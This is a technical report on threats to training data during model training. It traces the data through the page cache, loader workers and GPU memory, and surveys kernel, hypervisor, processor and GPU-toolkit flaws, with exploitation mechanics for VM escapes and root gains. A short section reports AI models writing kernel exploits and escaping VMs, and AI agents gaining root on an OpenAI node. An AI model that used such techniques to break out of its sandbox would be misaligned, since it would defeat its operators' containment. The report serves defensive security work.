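# Side-channel and operating-system threats to training data while a model is being trained

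## Where training data sits during training, and who could read it

Training a machine-learning model means running a dataset through it many times and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its errors become small. Some datasets are public. Others consist of hospital scans, bank records or a company's source code, and their owners have good reason to keep them private. Encryption protects data well on disk and on the network, because someone who steals a drive or taps a cable can't read the data without the key. But ordinary training needs the records unencrypted, because the processor does arithmetic on them.

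*Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)*, the Linux kernel documentation's manual for Linux's built-in encryption of directories, explains that once a user has loaded the key, encryption no longer hides the files from other people on the same machine. Only the kernel still protects them. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which controls memory and devices and keeps programs apart, so a bug in its code could expose the files. Anyone who gains root, the administrator account, can copy them freely.

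*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends encrypting data at rest, in transit and during processing. The three risks it examines in depth are the data supply chain, deliberately corrupted ("poisoned") data and data that drifts out of date. Its recommendation to encrypt data during processing addresses theft during training, but it doesn't analyze that threat.

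### Why the data is worth stealing

Some training data has a market price. *DLBOX* (Hur, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of hospitals that rent labelled MRI scans to startups, banks whose transaction histories train fraud detectors, and Reddit, which sells its users' posts to AI developers. A leaked copy of licensed text reduces the licence's value. Leaked medical records harm the patients as well as the hospital, and nobody can undo the leak.

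Companies use question-and-answer pairs to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Paying specialists to write them is expensive, but the files are tiny. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (Andersen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alpaca, a public collection of 52,002 question-and-answer pairs, takes up about 11 MiB. A set of that size written by doctors or lawyers would fit in an email attachment. Proprietary code is also compact, and it may contain passwords and access keys that programmers left in it.

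### The software that keeps jobs apart

The kernel separates programs mainly through virtual memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview* explains that every address a program uses is virtual, and that the processor translates it into a physical location using tables the kernel maintains. If those tables contain no entry leading to another program's memory, the program has no address for that memory and so cannot read it. A driver is the software that operates a device, such as the GPU that does most of the arithmetic in training. Much of a driver usually runs inside the kernel, with the kernel's powers, so a mistake there can be as serious as one in the rest of the kernel.

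Shared machines add further isolation through containers and virtual machines. A container is a packaged program that the kernel isolates from others on the same machine. Because all the containers share that kernel, a single flaw in it can undo the isolation of every one. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. The hypervisor is the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer and separates them, so an intruder who has taken over one virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor to reach another.

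A GPU can read main memory without going through the processor's address translation, so devices need their own access limits. A hardware unit called the IOMMU restricts which parts of main memory each device can reach.

In all these arrangements, the machine's owner can still read the data on it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this by using hardware to protect an area of memory from the host's operating system and hypervisor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes Intel's version, in which the hardware encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds. The hardware also produces a signed report of the software loaded at the start, which a data owner can check remotely before sending any data. This check is called attestation. Confidential computing means running a workload inside TEEs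 to protect its data while in use. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, presents it as the layer of protection that storage and network encryption don't provide.

### One training step

A model is a function $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, which number in the billions in a large language model. Training adjusts $\theta$ to bring the function's outputs close to the correct ones. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) describes the standard method, which repeats a short cycle for each small batch of records.

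In the forward pass the model computes an answer $f_\theta(x_i)$ for each record $x_i$ in the batch. Each layer of the model produces intermediate values on the way, the activations. A loss function $\ell$ then measures how far each answer lies from the correct one, $y_i$. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first and yields the gradient, the vector from which the program reads off how each parameter should change to reduce the error on the batch. For a batch of $B$ records it is

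$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big),$$

and the update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The records $x_i$ appear inside the formula for $g$. A gradient is not a copy of the batch, but it depends on the batch, and someone who holds the gradient and the model may be able to work backwards.

### The path of one batch

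The batch begins as part of a file on a solid-state drive or on network storage, in encrypted form if the owner has arranged that. It can stay there for years. When the training program reads the file, the kernel decrypts the contents and normally leaves a copy in the page cache, the part of main memory where it keeps recently read file data. (A program can bypass the cache with a special flag, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Cache* notes, but normal reads go through it.)

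The kernel keeps file data in the page cache until it needs the memory for something else, so a copy of the training data can remain after the job that read it has ended. *Characterizing the Performance of Accelerated Jetson Edge Devices* (2025), a study of training on small NVIDIA computers, reports emptying the cache before every run because data left over from one experiment would have sped up the next. File permissions, which the kernel enforces, keep other users from opening the cached files. By default, the kernel does not wipe a page when it frees it, and according to the Linux kernel documentation, parts of decrypted files may be recoverable from freed memory even after the key is gone. A start-up setting makes the kernel clear memory when it is freed, which slows the system somewhat.

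Data-loader workers handle the records next. In PyTorch, a widely used open-source training framework, these are separate processes that read records and prepare them for the model, for instance by unpacking a JPEG into an array of pixel values or turning text into numbered word fragments. The records are then in plain form in ordinary process memory, which virtual memory protects from other users but not from root. They typically stay there for seconds, until the GPU is ready, though in one medical-imaging job that Andersen and colleagues traced, a worker took about a minute to assemble a single batch.

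Data-loading workers can hold a large amount of training data in memory. By default, each worker prepares two batches in advance, according to PyTorch's *torch.utils.data* (2025). Andersen and colleagues trained an image model on ImageNet, a public set of 1.28 million pictures, in batches of 1,024. With 48 workers, memory use grew by 137 GiB. At the default setting, 48 workers would hold up to 98,304 prepared pictures at once, about one in thirteen of the dataset. Using 48 workers exposed more data without speeding up training, since eight workers trained the model just as fast with 31 GiB.

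This stage can also leave training data in shared-memory files and swap space. Workers hand batches to the main process through shared memory. In a non-default mode that PyTorch's *Multiprocessing package* (2016) describes, they do so through named files that can remain after a crash until someone deletes them or restarts the machine. PyTorch runs a clean-up program to catch these leftovers. When memory runs short, the kernel swaps idle pages of process memory out to disk. Andersen and colleagues saw 1.1 GiB swapped out when they restricted a small language-model job to 1 GiB of memory. Unless the administrator has encrypted the swap area too, decrypted data can end up back on a disk in readable form.

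The batch usually goes from the main process into pinned memory, which is host memory fixed in place so that a GPU can read and write it directly. The kernel cannot swap this memory out until the program that requested it releases it. The batch still contains the prepared records, but protecting them now depends on the GPU driver and the IOMMU as well as the kernel.

The GPU then copies the batch into its own memory, which is HBM on large training accelerators and GDDR on workstation and consumer cards. This memory also holds the parameters, gradients and activations. In Andersen and colleagues' largest language-model job, the batch and these together filled 72.5 of the 80 GiB on an NVIDIA H100. The input batch is needed for one step, which lasted under half a second at the speed they report. Activations last until the backward pass has used them. The driver and the GPU's memory controls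 keep other jobs out, but the contents are unencrypted. *CloakLM* (2026) states that this holds even in NVIDIA's confidential mode, where the hardware restricts who may read HBM without encrypting it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about the H100 but reports that the next generation, the B100, encrypts its memory, whereas *CloakLM* makes no exception for the B100 generation.

When several GPUs train one model, each commonly works on its own share of the batch, and they average their gradients before the update. In an eight-GPU job, Andersen and colleagues measured 29 to 42 GB/s per GPU during this exchange over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. On H100s, NVLink traffic is unprotected even in confidential mode, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*. An eavesdropper would have to handle this volume of data and would get gradients, not training records. The same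 job consumed only about 358 KiB of text per second in total, roughly the traffic of a video call, so a program that secretly copied out every record as the job read it would add very little to a data centre's network traffic.

Training leaves behind checkpoints, which are saved states from which a failed job can resume. A checkpoint contains the parameters and the optimizer state, which for Adam, the most common update rule, consists of running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Together these took up 18 GiB for one three-billion-parameter language model. A checkpoint doesn't contain the training records themselves. Ordinary file permissions protect checkpoints in storage, where they stay for as long as the developer keeps them. When a job saves in the background, another copy stays in host memory until the write finishes.

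### Leaks that need no break-in

Reading the data directly at any point on this path means getting past whatever protects it there. A side channel avoids this by leaking information through how a computation runs (its timing, memory accesses or power use) rather than through its output. For example, two programs on one processor often share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. By timing its own reads, one program can find out which parts of the cache the other has just used, without reading the other's data. If a sender and a receiver cooperate to pass messages this way, the side channel becomes a covert channel. One defence is an oblivious algorithm, whose sequence of memory accesses does not depend on the secret data.

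*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys side-channel attacks on machine-learning hardware and sorts their targets into the model's architecture, its parameters and its inputs. Most of the GPU and processor attacks it describes recover architecture or parameters. Attackers who rebuilt input images mostly did so by measuring the power use of specialised chips running finished models. Those attacks differ considerably from reading a training set off a GPU cluster, so a proven side channel does not by itself prove that training data can leak.

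### The finished model is a separate problem

Data can also escape after training, through the model itself. A language model may memorise passages, which a TEE does not prevent, and repeat them when a user finds the right prompt. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case and names differential privacy as the standard defence. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record can change the result by much, but it does not protect the plain copies in the page cache.

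An attacker can query a finished model without access to the training machine, but gets only the fragments the model retained. Reading host memory during training yields exact records, including those that leave no recoverable trace in the model. Hur and colleagues describe a case between these two, in which a developer's own training code handles a hospital's data and hides it in the model's parameters. Isolating the machine does not prevent this, because the developer eventually receives the model. Hur and colleagues conclude that preventing such leaks completely is infeasible.

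### Four attackers and three outcomes

The data an attacker can reach depends mostly on where they start. A co-tenant is another customer or user whose job runs on the same physical hardware. They have an ordinary account, container or virtual machine and no right to anyone else's data. An intruder with root has administrator powers on the system where the training runs, however they got them. A dishonest or compromised operator controls the host machine, its hypervisor and the software that assigns jobs. This operator may be a cloud company, one of its employees or a thief using an employee's credentials. Someone with physical access can remove drives, attach probes, or cut the power and read the data left in the memory chips.

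*SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly different scale, which puts root intruders and cloud administrators in a single class with privileged software access. For training data, the two are worth separating, because root access inside one virtual machine does not automatically expose the others, while the cloud operator has access from outside all of them. TEEs are designed to keep the operator out. The weakest attacker in *SoK* can only send queries to a deployed AI system, and so has little to work with before the model is finished. An attacker's position can also change, since a co-tenant who finds a flaw in the kernel can become root within minutes.

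Attacks also differ in what they reveal. Attackers may read the records themselves. They may learn facts about the records, such as how long a document is, what share of patients has a certain diagnosis, or whether a given person's scan is in the set (membership inference). Or they may learn only about the model or the job, such as how many layers the model has, how large its batches are, or when the job runs. Mo and colleagues similarly rank privacy attacks from data reconstruction, the most serious, to membership inference, the mildest. Reconstruction is hard to place because an image rebuilt from a gradient may be sharp or badly blurred. A reasonable test is whether someone could use the result in place of the original.

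The table shows what an attacker could get from each starting position on an ordinary training machine. "In principle" marks routes that exist in theory but whose practical yield has to be determined by experiment.

| Attacker | Records read | Facts about records learned | Only the model or job learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant with an ordinary account | Only through a flaw in the kernel, driver or hypervisor, or a careless file permission | In principle, where timing or memory accesses depend on the records | Through shared caches and competition for the GPU |
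| Intruder with root | Yes, from open files, the page cache and process memory | Yes, by reading the records | Yes |
| Dishonest or compromised operator | Yes, unless a TEE keeps the host out | In principle through side channels, even with a TEE | Yes; job size and duration show even with a TEE |
| Person with physical access | In principle, from memory while the machine runs or just after it stops | In principle, through power use and radio emissions | Through power use and radio emissions |

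## Flaws in the operating system kernel and the hypervisor

A co-tenant who wants someone else's records needs a bug in the software that keeps users apart. A kernel bug can turn an ordinary account into root, and a virtual machine (the guest) can reach the computer it runs on (the host) through a bug in the host's software. Collecting the data afterwards takes much less skill. Root can read the mounted dataset, cached files and process memory, and can copy storage credentials, the passwords or tokens with which a job fetches its data. A credential may be more useful to the attacker than anything else on the machine, because memory holds only part of a large dataset at any moment, while the credential may give access to all of it, from another computer, until somebody revokes it.

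Root on the host also exposes every guest that no TEE protects, because a guest's memory is a region of the host's memory.

Researchers who demonstrate these attacks usually run a harmless program as root and don't go on to copy a dataset. When a flaw gives full root, this hardly weakens the evidence that an attacker could steal the data, since root can read files by design. Stealing a dataset through a flaw that leaks only small pieces of memory can take much more work than the demonstration did.

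### PwnEscape

In August 2026 Vercel, a cloud company that runs customers' code in isolated sandboxes, offered up to $1 million in rewards to anyone who could break out of them. A program called Firecracker runs each sandbox as a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Vercel treats the microVM, rather than the container inside it, as the security boundary, and assumes the code inside is fully hostile. Within three days Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found the flaw now known as PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999).

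The flaw is in the host kernel's ordinary networking code. A guest that sends a packet can leave the host to fill in the checksum, a short number that lets the receiver detect transmission errors. The guest tells the host where in the packet to write the checksum. *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026), an advisory from the Linux distribution AlmaLinux, explains that the host didn't compare that position with the packet's IPv4 header, which sits at the front and holds the addresses and the header's own length. A guest could therefore make the host write the checksum over a header that the kernel had already read and acted on.

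In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo attributes the mistake partly to measuring positions in a packet in two ways. A packet can arrive with outer headers in front of the IPv4 header, which the kernel later skips or removes, so a position that is far enough from the start of the whole packet may still fall inside the IPv4 header. In Yibelo's example, the misplaced write changed the header-length field from 5 to 15. The field counts in units of four bytes, so a 20-byte header appeared to be 60 bytes long. The code that splits large packets into fragments used the new value and copied bytes that didn't belong to the packet, and these went back to the attacker.

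The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Yibelo demonstrated only one of the flaw's three effects, the memory leak, on Vercel's live service. The leak exposed about 32 bytes per packet for as long as the guest kept sending. Yibelo crashed a host and ran code on one as root only on pwn.ai's own machines, which were set up to match Vercel's. Vercel says that none of the reports it received showed access to customers' data. The researchers had an incentive to seek such access, because Vercel offered its highest reward, $50,000 per report, for reading or changing another customer's data.

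At 32 bytes per packet, a document of 100 kB takes

$$\frac{100{,}000}{32} = 3{,}125 \text{ packets},$$

and a gibibyte takes $2^{30}/32 = 33{,}554{,}432$, about 34 million. The 11 MiB Alpaca collection would need about 360,000. These numbers are not prohibitive. A guest that sent 10,000 packets per second, a rate chosen only for illustration, would pass the gibibyte mark in 56 minutes.

But the attacker can't count on those bytes being the right ones. In the leak on Vercel's hosts, the fragmentation code copied whatever lay just past the packet's own data, and nothing in the published mechanism let the guest pick an address. The counts above are therefore a minimum, which assumes that the wanted document leaks in order and without repeats. The memory around a network packet probably contains parts of other packets or leftovers from earlier use. Some of that could be training data, for instance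 on a host that reads datasets over the network, but an attacker would have to separate it from everything else. Short secrets are a more realistic target. A 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes, and many access tokens are not much longer.

The laboratory work went much further. Yibelo's *Firecracker VM Escape* describes a later stage in which the guest had access to selected parts of the host's physical memory. From inside the guest, the team located the Firecracker process that managed it, took over one of that process's threads and ran code as root on the host, while the guest kept running. An attacker with that control could choose what to read, including the page cache and other guests' memory. This access, which would be enough to read any unprotected training record, was shown on a test machine. On a live cloud, PwnEscape leaked host memory that the attacker didn't choose.

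AlmaLinux traces the vulnerable code to two changes, from 2008 and 2010, which means it was in the kernel for about 18 years. The fix, a single change by Michael Tsirkin of Red Hat, makes the kernel check at five places in the networking code that the checksum position doesn't point into the IPv4 header. The Hacker News calls the change deliberately partial. Tsirkin describes it as a "defence in depth measure" and mentions a fuller check at the point where packets enter the kernel.

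Vendors disagreed about the flaw's severity. *PwnEscape* (Blanco, 2026) lists a score of 9.3 out of 10 from the kernel's own security team, 8.8 from Red Hat and only "Medium" from Ubuntu. An operator who schedules updates by severity could have treated the flaw as an emergency or as routine, depending on the distribution. The kernel team's score is the more sensible guide for a host that runs virtual machines for strangers.

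In July, Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) covered Januscape, another guest escape from the same year as PwnEscape. The flaw gave a guest root on its host on both Intel and AMD processors. It was in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines and keeps them separate.

### Flaws that turn an ordinary account into root

On many clusters, users share one kernel that separates their jobs by account or container, rather than each having a virtual machine. A flaw that lets a local user gain root access is then enough to reach everyone's data. An outsider could exploit such a flaw through a tampered software package, since a package runs with the permissions of whoever installs it and training code commonly depends on many packages.

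Copy Fail, a flaw that the security firm Theori disclosed in 2026, had been in the kernel since 2017. According to E2B, a company that sells microVM sandboxes, it lets any unprivileged process write four bytes into the page cache. An attacker can gain root by writing those bytes into the cached copy of a program that runs with root's rights, because the kernel will then run the altered program. Decrypted training files also remain in the page cache after a job has read them, but Copy Fail doesn't let the attacker read that memory, so the attacker must gain root before reading the records.

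Copy Fail is worse than most kernel bugs partly because it is deterministic, meaning that it works every time. Many other flaws are race conditions, where the attacker has to make two operations collide at the right instant, and a failed attempt may crash the machine and alert its operator. AlmaLinux's *CVE-2026-98276* (2026) describes one such flaw, a race in the kernel's socket code that any local account can exploit and that can leave the kernel using memory it has already released.

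Copy Fail also works across containers, because all containers on a host share one page cache. A change made from one container affects any other that uses the same cached file. The file on disk doesn't change, so an investigator who examines only the disk will find nothing wrong. Theori named clusters that run Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, among the first that should install the fix. E2B has a commercial interest in making containers look weak, but containers on the same host do share a page cache.

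Dirty Frag, another 2026 flaw that gives an attacker root access, also corrupts the page cache. A comparison also titled *Dirty Frag* tested the attack in a container and in a microVM. In the microVM, the attack corrupted only the guest kernel's page cache and did not reach the host, even though the code there started with more privileges than the code in the container. Root access inside the microVM would still expose any dataset there, so the separation protects other users' data but not the data of a user whose own job contains the hostile code.

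Another flaw of the same kind appeared in October. AlmaLinux's *ZDI-CAN-33367* (2026) describes a bug that lets an unprivileged user change files they have permission to read but not write, again through the cached copy. The fixes for Copy Fail and Dirty Frag had clearly not removed every mistake in how the kernel protects cached files. On a training cluster, a user with read access to a shared dataset could also use such a flaw to alter the cached records that everyone else trains on.

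Attackers can exploit some kernel flaws without an account on the machine. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reports a flaw that Anthropic exploited to run commands as root on servers that use Multipath TCP, an extension that lets one connection use several network routes. Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux had no fix when the article appeared. The flaw in AlmaLinux's *NoisyTCP (CVE-2026-99288)* (2026) lets a remote attacker crash a machine but not read from it. A crash can interrupt a training run without revealing a training record, but some machines save an image of kernel memory to disk when they crash, and operators should treat those images as sensitive. Firewalls normally keep strangers on the internet away from training nodes, but they help less against another user inside the same cluster.

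### Datasets on a shared file server

Clusters often keep datasets on a central server and mount them on each training machine through NFS, the Network File System, which makes a remote directory look like a local one. On Linux, the client and server code both normally run in the kernel, so an attacker who controls one machine could use a flaw in that code to compromise the kernel at the other end.

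In NFS's traditional security mode, the server accepts whatever user ID each client machine sends. It usually denies root privileges to requests from a client's root user, a precaution called root squashing. But an intruder with root on one training machine can act as another user and get that user's files without exploiting any flaw in NFS. A root exploit on the least protected node can therefore expose every dataset that the server exports to that node, including those of users who have never run a job there.

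Kerberos, an authentication system that NFS supports, makes each user prove their identity to the server. This limits the damage from a compromised machine mostly to users whose credentials are on it. Exporting each dataset only to the machines that need it also limits the damage, and takes little beyond the administrator's time.

A flaw in the server's code is more serious because the server holds all the datasets. In 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find one that had been in Linux's NFS server since 2003. An attacker who controlled two clients could make the server write a 1,056-byte reply into a 112-byte buffer, overwriting adjacent kernel memory. This could lead to full control of the server, though copying a dataset would take further steps. The attacker would also first have to connect to the server, which on most clusters means starting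 from a machine inside the cluster.

### When the processor leaks across the boundary

The kernel and the hypervisor rely on the processor to enforce their rules, and transient-execution attacks exploit cases where it does so too late. To save time, processors guess which instructions will come next and run them early. After a wrong guess, the processor discards the results, but its cache still contains traces of the memory those instructions touched. An attacker steers the guess so that the discarded instructions touch different memory locations depending on a secret, then works out which locations they touched by timing memory accesses. This side channel reveals the contents of memory.

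Spectre, published in 2018, makes a processor mispredict which way a program will branch. L1TF, published the same year, affects Intel processors. When a program uses an address that the page tables mark as absent, a vulnerable processor briefly computes with whatever data its innermost cache holds for the physical address in the page-table entry. A guest can write its own page tables, so it could read data that the host or another guest had left in the cache of the same processor core.

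Manufacturers and kernel developers have since added defences, but researchers have kept finding gaps. In 2025, a group at ETH Zurich published two attacks. With Branch Privilege Injection, an ordinary program read kernel memory on an Intel machine at 5.6 KiB per second. The memory it could read includes the page cache, because Linux keeps nearly all physical memory mapped for the kernel's use. With VMScape, a guest on an AMD Zen 4 machine read the memory of QEMU, the host program that managed it, at 32 bytes per second.

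| Amount of data | At 5.6 KiB per second (program reading the kernel) | At 32 bytes per second (guest reading its host program) |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | Under a hundredth of a second | 1 second |
| 100 kB document | 17 seconds | 52 minutes |
| 11 MiB set of question-and-answer pairs | 34 minutes | 4.2 days |
| 1 GiB | 52 hours | 388 days |

These times exclude the search for the right address, which can take longer than the reading. Even so, the faster attack could copy a small, expensive set of training examples in an afternoon. The slower one is practical only for keys and credentials, and the Zurich group used it to extract a disk-encryption key. Both attacks let the attacker choose which memory to read, unlike the PwnEscape leak on Vercel's hosts.

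Those speeds come from the researchers' own machines. A real cloud adds noise from other customers, and until 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that such attacks would work there. Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam then combined L1TF with a Spectre-type flaw and, on Google's cloud, extracted a web server's private key from a victim virtual machine they had set up. On Amazon's cloud, the same approach leaked some of the host's data but none from other guests. Amazon's hypervisor keeps guests' memory out of its own address space, which left much less data for the attack to reach. This is a stronger defence than fixing processor flaws one at a time, because it also limits the data that future flaws can expose.

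Updates to the kernel and the processor's microcode block the published variants but reduce speed somewhat. Operators can also stop two customers from using the same core at once, or clear the innermost cache whenever the processor switches to a guest. Renting the whole machine prevents attacks from other customers on it, but a hostile program inside the customer's own job could still carry out an attack.

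### How AI has changed the supply of flaws

Finding a kernel flaw and turning it into a working exploit used to take a specialist weeks or months. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model found 948 distinct Linux kernel flaws in one scan and built a working root exploit for each, at a cost of roughly $1,280 per flaw, or about $1.2 million in all. Google paid almost 200 times as much, $250,000, for Januscape, though the two figures are not directly comparable because a guest escape is rarer than a local root flaw and a bounty isn't a production cost. Still, $1,280 is small compared with the value of many private datasets, and an attacker with an ordinary account needs only one working exploit.

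People outside the large laboratories also get results. Yibelo's team used the publicly known model GPT-5.6 Sol as its main reasoning engine for PwnEscape, while humans chose the questions and checked the findings on real machines. *MAD Bugs*, by the security firm Calif, describes a project that needed even less direction. After a handful of prompts, Claude wrote about 1,500 lines of code that escaped from a virtual machine in UTM. UTM is a desktop program that includes its own copy of QEMU, and Calif's first prompt asked for flaws that QEMU's developers had already repaired but UTM's older copy might still contain. An attacker can use any published fix this way to learn about the flaw in machines that haven't installed it.

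Defenders can also use AI to find kernel flaws. A news summary in Linux Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* calls version 7.4 of the kernel "much healthier" thanks to AI. Each repair permanently removes a flaw from later versions, and if AI finds old bugs faster than programmers write new ones, the kernel should become harder to break. But the kernel has nearly 42 million lines of code to search, and repairs protect a training cluster only after someone installs them. For at least the next few years, operators will benefit only if they update quickly, and those who don't are probably worse off than they were before AI could analyze kernel code.

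### Patching during a long training run

Between 16 October and 16 November 2026, AlmaLinux announced patched kernels for four flaws, or about one every ten days. At that pace, it would announce patches for six during a two-month training run. Patched kernels for ZDI-CAN-33367 were ready for testing two days after the report reached public mailing lists. Even a fast response can come too late, as with a root exploit that Linux Magazine says became public before the flaw had a fix or an official number.

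Known but unpatched flaws are also a problem. In July 2026, AI agents gained root on an OpenAI worker node through a kernel flaw that was already public.

An installed kernel update takes effect only after a restart, unless the operator uses live patching. In *PwnEscape*, the small Swiss hosting firm Cyberdine Systems admits that when it checked its own server in October, it found a newer kernel installed but the old one still running, because a restart was pending. An inventory of installed packages would have shown that server as up to date.

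Operators of long training runs have a reason to put off restarts, because the machines in a large job work together at every step and restarting one normally halts them all. The downtime looks small, however. If saving a checkpoint, restarting and reloading took one hour, doing it every ten days would take up about 0.4 percent of the run. A planned stop also loses almost no work, because the operator can save immediately beforehand. It is harder to make sure that a new kernel works with the drivers for the GPUs and the fast network, and that every machine restarts properly. Operators can handle both problems if the cluster has spare machines and a small test group. Fixing many flaws doesn't require many restarts, because one kernel release can contain hundreds of fixes and needs only one restart.

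Live patching replaces faulty functions in the kernel while it runs, so the job doesn't have to stop. It works well for small corrections, such as the added checks that closed PwnEscape, but much less well for changes to the kernel's data structures. Vendors also prepare live patches for only some flaws and some kernel versions, and drivers from outside the kernel, such as GPU drivers, usually need their own updates. Live patching is therefore a good way to protect a machine until its next planned restart, but the restart should still go ahead. Neither live patching nor restarting shuts out an intruder who has already copied the storage credentials, so after a serious root flaw, operators of shared machines should replace those credentials as well.

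### Smaller kernels and stronger walls

An operator can also reduce the number of flaws an attacker can reach. Much of the kernel's code supports hardware, file systems and network protocols that a training machine never uses, and administrators can switch many of these off. This would have protected an unpatched server from the Multipath TCP flaw, but not from PwnEscape, because a host that connects guests to a network can hardly do without IPv4. The risk therefore depends more on how much of the code an untrusted user can trigger than on the kernel's size.

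Virtual machines apply the same idea to the boundary between users. The *Dirty Frag* comparison puts Firecracker at about 50,000 lines, against tens of millions in Linux, and argues that an escape would need a bug either there or in KVM. PwnEscape was in neither. The host's networking code and the code behind virtual disks and other devices also handle whatever guests send, so they are part of the boundary between guest and host too. The argument still holds in a weaker form, because an attacker in a virtual machine needs a second, rarer flaw to reach the host. Copy Fail and Dirty Frag could cross between containers because the containers shared a kernel, and separate kernels confined both. For users who don't trust one another, virtual machines are clearly a better choice than containers.

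Customers who rent a virtual machine depend on their provider to update the host's kernel because, as Cyberdine Systems points out, they can't update it themselves or even see which version it runs. The firm suggests asking the provider whether it has updated the host and restarted it since. After PwnEscape, several providers restarted their machines within days. A customer who gets no clear answer can move to another provider, rent a machine with no other tenants, or use a TEE.

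## Failures of isolation between jobs on a GPU

Two jobs on one GPU may not be safe from each other even if the kernel is fully patched. The GPU has its own memory and its own address tables, and the software that connects it to containers runs as root on the host. Researchers have broken isolation at each of these points, and several of the attacks read another program's data directly.

### How a GPU separates its users

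The part of a training program that runs on an NVIDIA GPU gets its memory through the driver. As Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPUBreach*, the driver builds separate page tables for each process, and a memory-management unit on the card looks up every address in them, much as the processor does for main memory.

The GPU's page tables are stored in the card's memory chips, along with the data. Each entry gives the location of a block of memory. A GPU can read both the card's memory and the host's main memory, so two bits in the entry indicate which one holds the block. Anyone who can alter an entry can point it at another job's data or at the host's.

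Jobs can share a GPU in several ways. With time-slicing, they take turns, and *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) gives 250 milliseconds as the default turn in common scheduling tools. A paused job's data stays in GPU memory during the other jobs' turns, so only the page tables protect it. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets several programs run at once. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA offers mainly on data-centre cards, divides the hardware itself and gives each partition its own memory channels. Of these methods, MIG best prevents one job from directly reading another's data, though partitions may still affect one another's timing.

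Large training runs normally occupy whole GPUs, and often whole machines. Smaller jobs, such as adapting an existing model to a hospital's records, more often share a GPU, and their data can be just as sensitive.

### Container tools that exposed the host

A container can't use the host's GPU until another program makes the GPU available inside it. For NVIDIA cards, that program is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which adds the GPU's device files and the matching driver libraries to the container as it starts. The toolkit does this from outside the container with root privileges, while handling an image (the packaged files and settings from which the container starts) that a stranger may have built.

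CVE-2024-0132, which the security firm Wiz found in 2024, was a race condition in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The toolkit checked a file path before using it, and a malicious container image could change where the path led in between. This could expose the host's whole file system inside the container. The access was read-only, which is enough to copy a dataset. The attacker could also reach the control channel of the host's container software and use it to start new containers with root privileges. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, and the remaining vulnerability is tracked as CVE-2025-23359.

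Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a simpler flaw from 2025, CVE-2025-23266, which let an attacker gain root on the host with a three-line image file. The toolkit runs small helper programs on the host while it sets up a container, and one of them accepted settings from the image. An attacker could use those settings to make the helper load code from the image, which then ran as root outside the container. This attack was much more reliable than the one from 2024 because the attacker didn't have to win a race.

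The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 and quotes an NVIDIA advisory that lists information disclosure as a possible result. The flaw affected every version of the toolkit before 1.17.8. Cloud services that run different customers' containers side by side on one GPU machine were most at risk, since one hostile customer could have reached all the others. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, the official record of the flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks as of 18 July 2025. That was only days after the disclosure, so it is weak evidence about what happened later.

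An attacker who gains root this way can read the host's training data, just as they could through a kernel flaw, and can also read the GPU's memory. In their laboratory, Lin, Yan and colleagues modified the open-source part of NVIDIA's driver and used it to copy the card's entire physical memory. An intruder with root could do the same.

Updating the toolkit fixes these vulnerabilities. A provider can limit the damage from future ones by giving each customer a separate virtual machine and running the toolkit inside it. An image that escapes its container then gains root access only to that customer's virtual machine. As with kernel flaws, this doesn't protect a customer who runs a tampered image on their own dataset.

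### Data left behind in GPU memory

When a job ends, the driver takes back its memory, but the old data stays in the chips until something erases or overwrites it. If the driver gives that memory to another program without clearing it, the new program can read the old data.

Early research showed that one program could read data another had left on a GPU. *CUDA Leaks* (2013) exploited registers, the small, fast storage next to a GPU's arithmetic units. When a program reserves more registers than the hardware has, the surplus goes into the card's main memory. The attacking program reserved 32 KB of registers and copied their contents without first writing to them. In two runs it obtained 64 KB from a process that had reserved 32 MB, or about one part in 500. In 2014, Sangho Lee and colleagues used leftover GPU memory to work out which web pages a browser had displayed. In *Vulnerable GPU Memory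 Management* (2016), Zhou, Diao and colleagues recovered raw data that ordinary programs had left behind, including credit card numbers and the text of emails.

*A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) describes leaks of this kind on server, consumer and mobile GPUs. As a remedy, it reports overwriting memory with zeros or misleading values before a new program can use it, and having a second process erase the data if the first one crashes.

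These early attacks would have fully exposed a training batch, because it sits in the same main GPU memory as the data they recovered. The attacker would have obtained whatever was there when the job stopped, meaning the last batch or two. For an ImageNet job with batches of 1,024 images, one batch is 0.08 percent of the dataset.

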